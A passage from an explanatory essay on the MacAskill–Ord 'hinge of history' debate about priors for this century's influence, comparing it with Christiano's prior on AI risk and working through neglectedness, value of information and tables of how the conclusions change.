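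Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 10% requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11,000. MacAskill says a randomised trial that just reaches the usual significance threshold provides a factor of about 3. He also estimates the factor from history. Suppose people at the most influential time would certainly see apparent signs of it, while people in other centuries would see equally convincing signs 1% of the time. The signs then have a Bayes factor of 100, which raises 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The 1% seems a cautious guess, because the founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars could all have looked decisive to people at the time. After considering the evidence, he gave a probability of 0.1% to 1%.

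MacAskill's practical question was whether to spend resources now or save them. Money invested at a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above economic growth, the money's share of the world economy also grows about sevenfold. But extinction would make the savings useless. If the risk is one in six each century, the chance that anyone is alive to spend them after 200 years is 69%, which reduces the expected gain in share from sevenfold to about fivefold. Saving could still be the better choice if people will know more by then.

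### Ord's prior in favour of early centuries

Ord replied in the comments that a uniform prior was the wrong choice. The future has no fixed end, so he thought the probability should decline with time instead of staying level up to an arbitrary date. Extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can also happen only once, so if it happens early, it can't happen in a later century.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no such event has happened, Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 2,000 for the coming century, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 1 in 4,000. Ord preferred to measure history in lives, which raises the probabilities to about 5% and 2.5%, because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today.

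| Prior | Probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, one in a trillion trillion people's history | 1 in a million trillion | About 100,000 trillion |
| MacAskill, one in 100 trillion people's history | 1 in 100 million | About 11 million |
| MacAskill, all expected centuries | 1 in a million | About 110,000 |
| MacAskill, first tenth of the centuries | 1 in 100,000 | About 11,000 |
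| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 | About 220 to 440 |
| Ord, counting lives | 2.5% to 5% | About 2 to 4 |

(The first two rows are for being among the million most influential people.)

Ord's highest figure is 50,000 times MacAskill's 1 in a million. Evidence too weak to overcome MacAskill's prior could be more than enough to overcome Ord's. But MacAskill asked how likely we are to have the most influence, while Ord asked how likely a decisive event is. A decisive event could happen this century without anyone being able to affect it.

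MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule goes wrong when applied to superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew billions would follow. If exactly three people were ever to live, their chances of being the most influential would be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4 instead of 1. The answer also depends on whether the count starts with our species, with agriculture or with the Industrial Revolution.

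Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives in general, but he thought it suited events that prevent their own repetition. He also thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it implied almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century. This is a serious objection, because we can't learn that nuclear war is unlikely just by assuming that civilisation will last a very long time.

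With time measured in centuries, Ord's prior gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that a decisive event would not have happened by now. Someone who began by giving equal weight to both priors should therefore give Ord's much less weight after 2,000 centuries without one. Ord accepted that this could reduce or eliminate the effect of mixing the priors. Another participant averaged over several simple patterns and estimated about a 2% chance that the most influential moment would come in the next ten centuries, or 0.2% per century. That is within the range MacAskill reached after considering the evidence.

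A commenter also objected that Ord's prior makes a decisive century likely mainly in histories that end soon. Ord answered that even if a huge future is unlikely, each tenfold increase in its size adds the same amount to its expected value, so the total has no limit. The commenter noted that this fails if population has a maximum. Ord's answer also brings back the worry about tiny probabilities of vast value.

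In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticised both of MacAskill's main arguments and found his definition of influence ambiguous. MacAskill has since become less sceptical and now thinks humanity is entering one of its most critical periods. He discussed his earlier view about five years after his original post, in the "Will was wrong(ish)" section of an interview with 80,000 Hours.

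### The resemblance to Christiano's prior

MacAskill and Christiano both calculate their priors by dividing the maximum number of candidates that can be exceptional by the total number of candidates, which are centuries for MacAskill and problems for Christiano.

Both priors are most convincing for a candidate chosen at random, which neither our century nor AI is. Our century comes early and has unusually fast growth, and these facts can greatly raise the probability before anyone examines a detailed argument. Both priors also depend on how people divide up the candidates, into centuries or lives for one prior and into broad or narrow problems for the other.

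MacAskill's limit is stricter in one respect, because there can be only one most influential century however the future goes, while Christiano's limit depends on how much value remains. But many problems can be worth working on without being the largest, just as people can do a lot of good in a century that isn't the most influential. MacAskill thought that work on existential risk might deserve significant resources whether the probability that this is the most influential century was 30% or 0.1%.

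### What can outweigh the prior

The value of one person's work on a problem depends on *f*, on how much of the loss people can prevent, and on how much that work adds to what others are already doing. Differences in the last two can easily be as large as the differences between priors.

How much an extra person contributes can depend heavily on how neglected the problem is. If each doubling of a field's workforce solves the same amount of the problem, one more person in a field of 100 does about 100 times as much as one more in a field of 10,000. A commenter on MacAskill's post argued that founding a field such as AI safety does far more good per person than later expanding it by 1%. If the number of people working on AI safety has grown tenfold since Christiano's interview, an extra person's contribution may have fallen about as much as if *f* had dropped from 10% to 1%.

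Christiano also had a prior about how hard problems are to solve. He told AI Impacts that many randomly generated algorithm problems are impossible, but that people can solve many of the others within a year and many more within 10 or 100 years. He thought few clearly stated problems are solvable only with enormous effort, which made him fairly hopeful that alignment would be manageable. He was less sure about messier problems, which he thought were less likely to be impossible but more likely to need a great deal of work. If alignment is mostly a messy problem, the record of clearly stated problems is weak evidence about what a thousand people could achieve.

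It can also be worth finding out more before committing resources. MacAskill gives the example of someone with a 60% chance of making the right choice, which would produce 1 unit of value. If new information would raise her chance to 80%, she should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to get it.

The same reasoning applies to Christiano's prior. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has an *f* of 10% and a 90% chance that it has an *f* of 0.01%. Her average estimate for AI is about 1%, so she would rather fund work on another problem with an *f* of 2%, if money goes equally far on both. If she could find out which figure was correct, she would switch to AI if its *f* turned out to be 10%. The average *f* of the problem she funds would then rise from 2% to 2.8%, so she should be willing to spend up to 29% of her budget on finding out. This assumes she gets the answer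 in time to use it.

The final table shows how these conclusions change when the prior odds fall by a factor of ten or a thousand and the evidence stays the same. If AI either destroys all value or none, its *f* falls from 10% to about 1% when the odds fall by a factor of ten, and to about 0.01% when they fall by a factor of a thousand. The last row uses the donor's 10% prior instead.

| Conclusion | Original prior | Tenfold lower | Thousandfold lower |
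|---|---|---|---|
| One person's work on AI saves more than 1,000 lives, counting only people alive today | Yes | Yes | No |
| It saves more than 1,000 lives, counting 10 quadrillion future people | Yes | Yes | Yes, for someone who accepts very small probabilities |
| AI deserves priority over an equally neglected and solvable problem with an *f* of 2% | Yes | No | No |
| AI deserves priority over that problem if one person can make ten times as much progress on AI | Yes | Yes | No |
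| A 10% cut in this century's risk gains 0.1*v*, if the risk is the same in every century | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same cut gains more than *v*, if the risk falls to 0.01% after this century | Yes | Yes | No |
| The donor should be willing to spend more than 1% of her budget on finding out | Yes | Yes | No |

Raising the prior has less effect, because *f* can't exceed 100%. Multiplying the prior odds by ten would raise an *f* of 10% to only 53%, and every answer in the "Original prior" column would stay the same.
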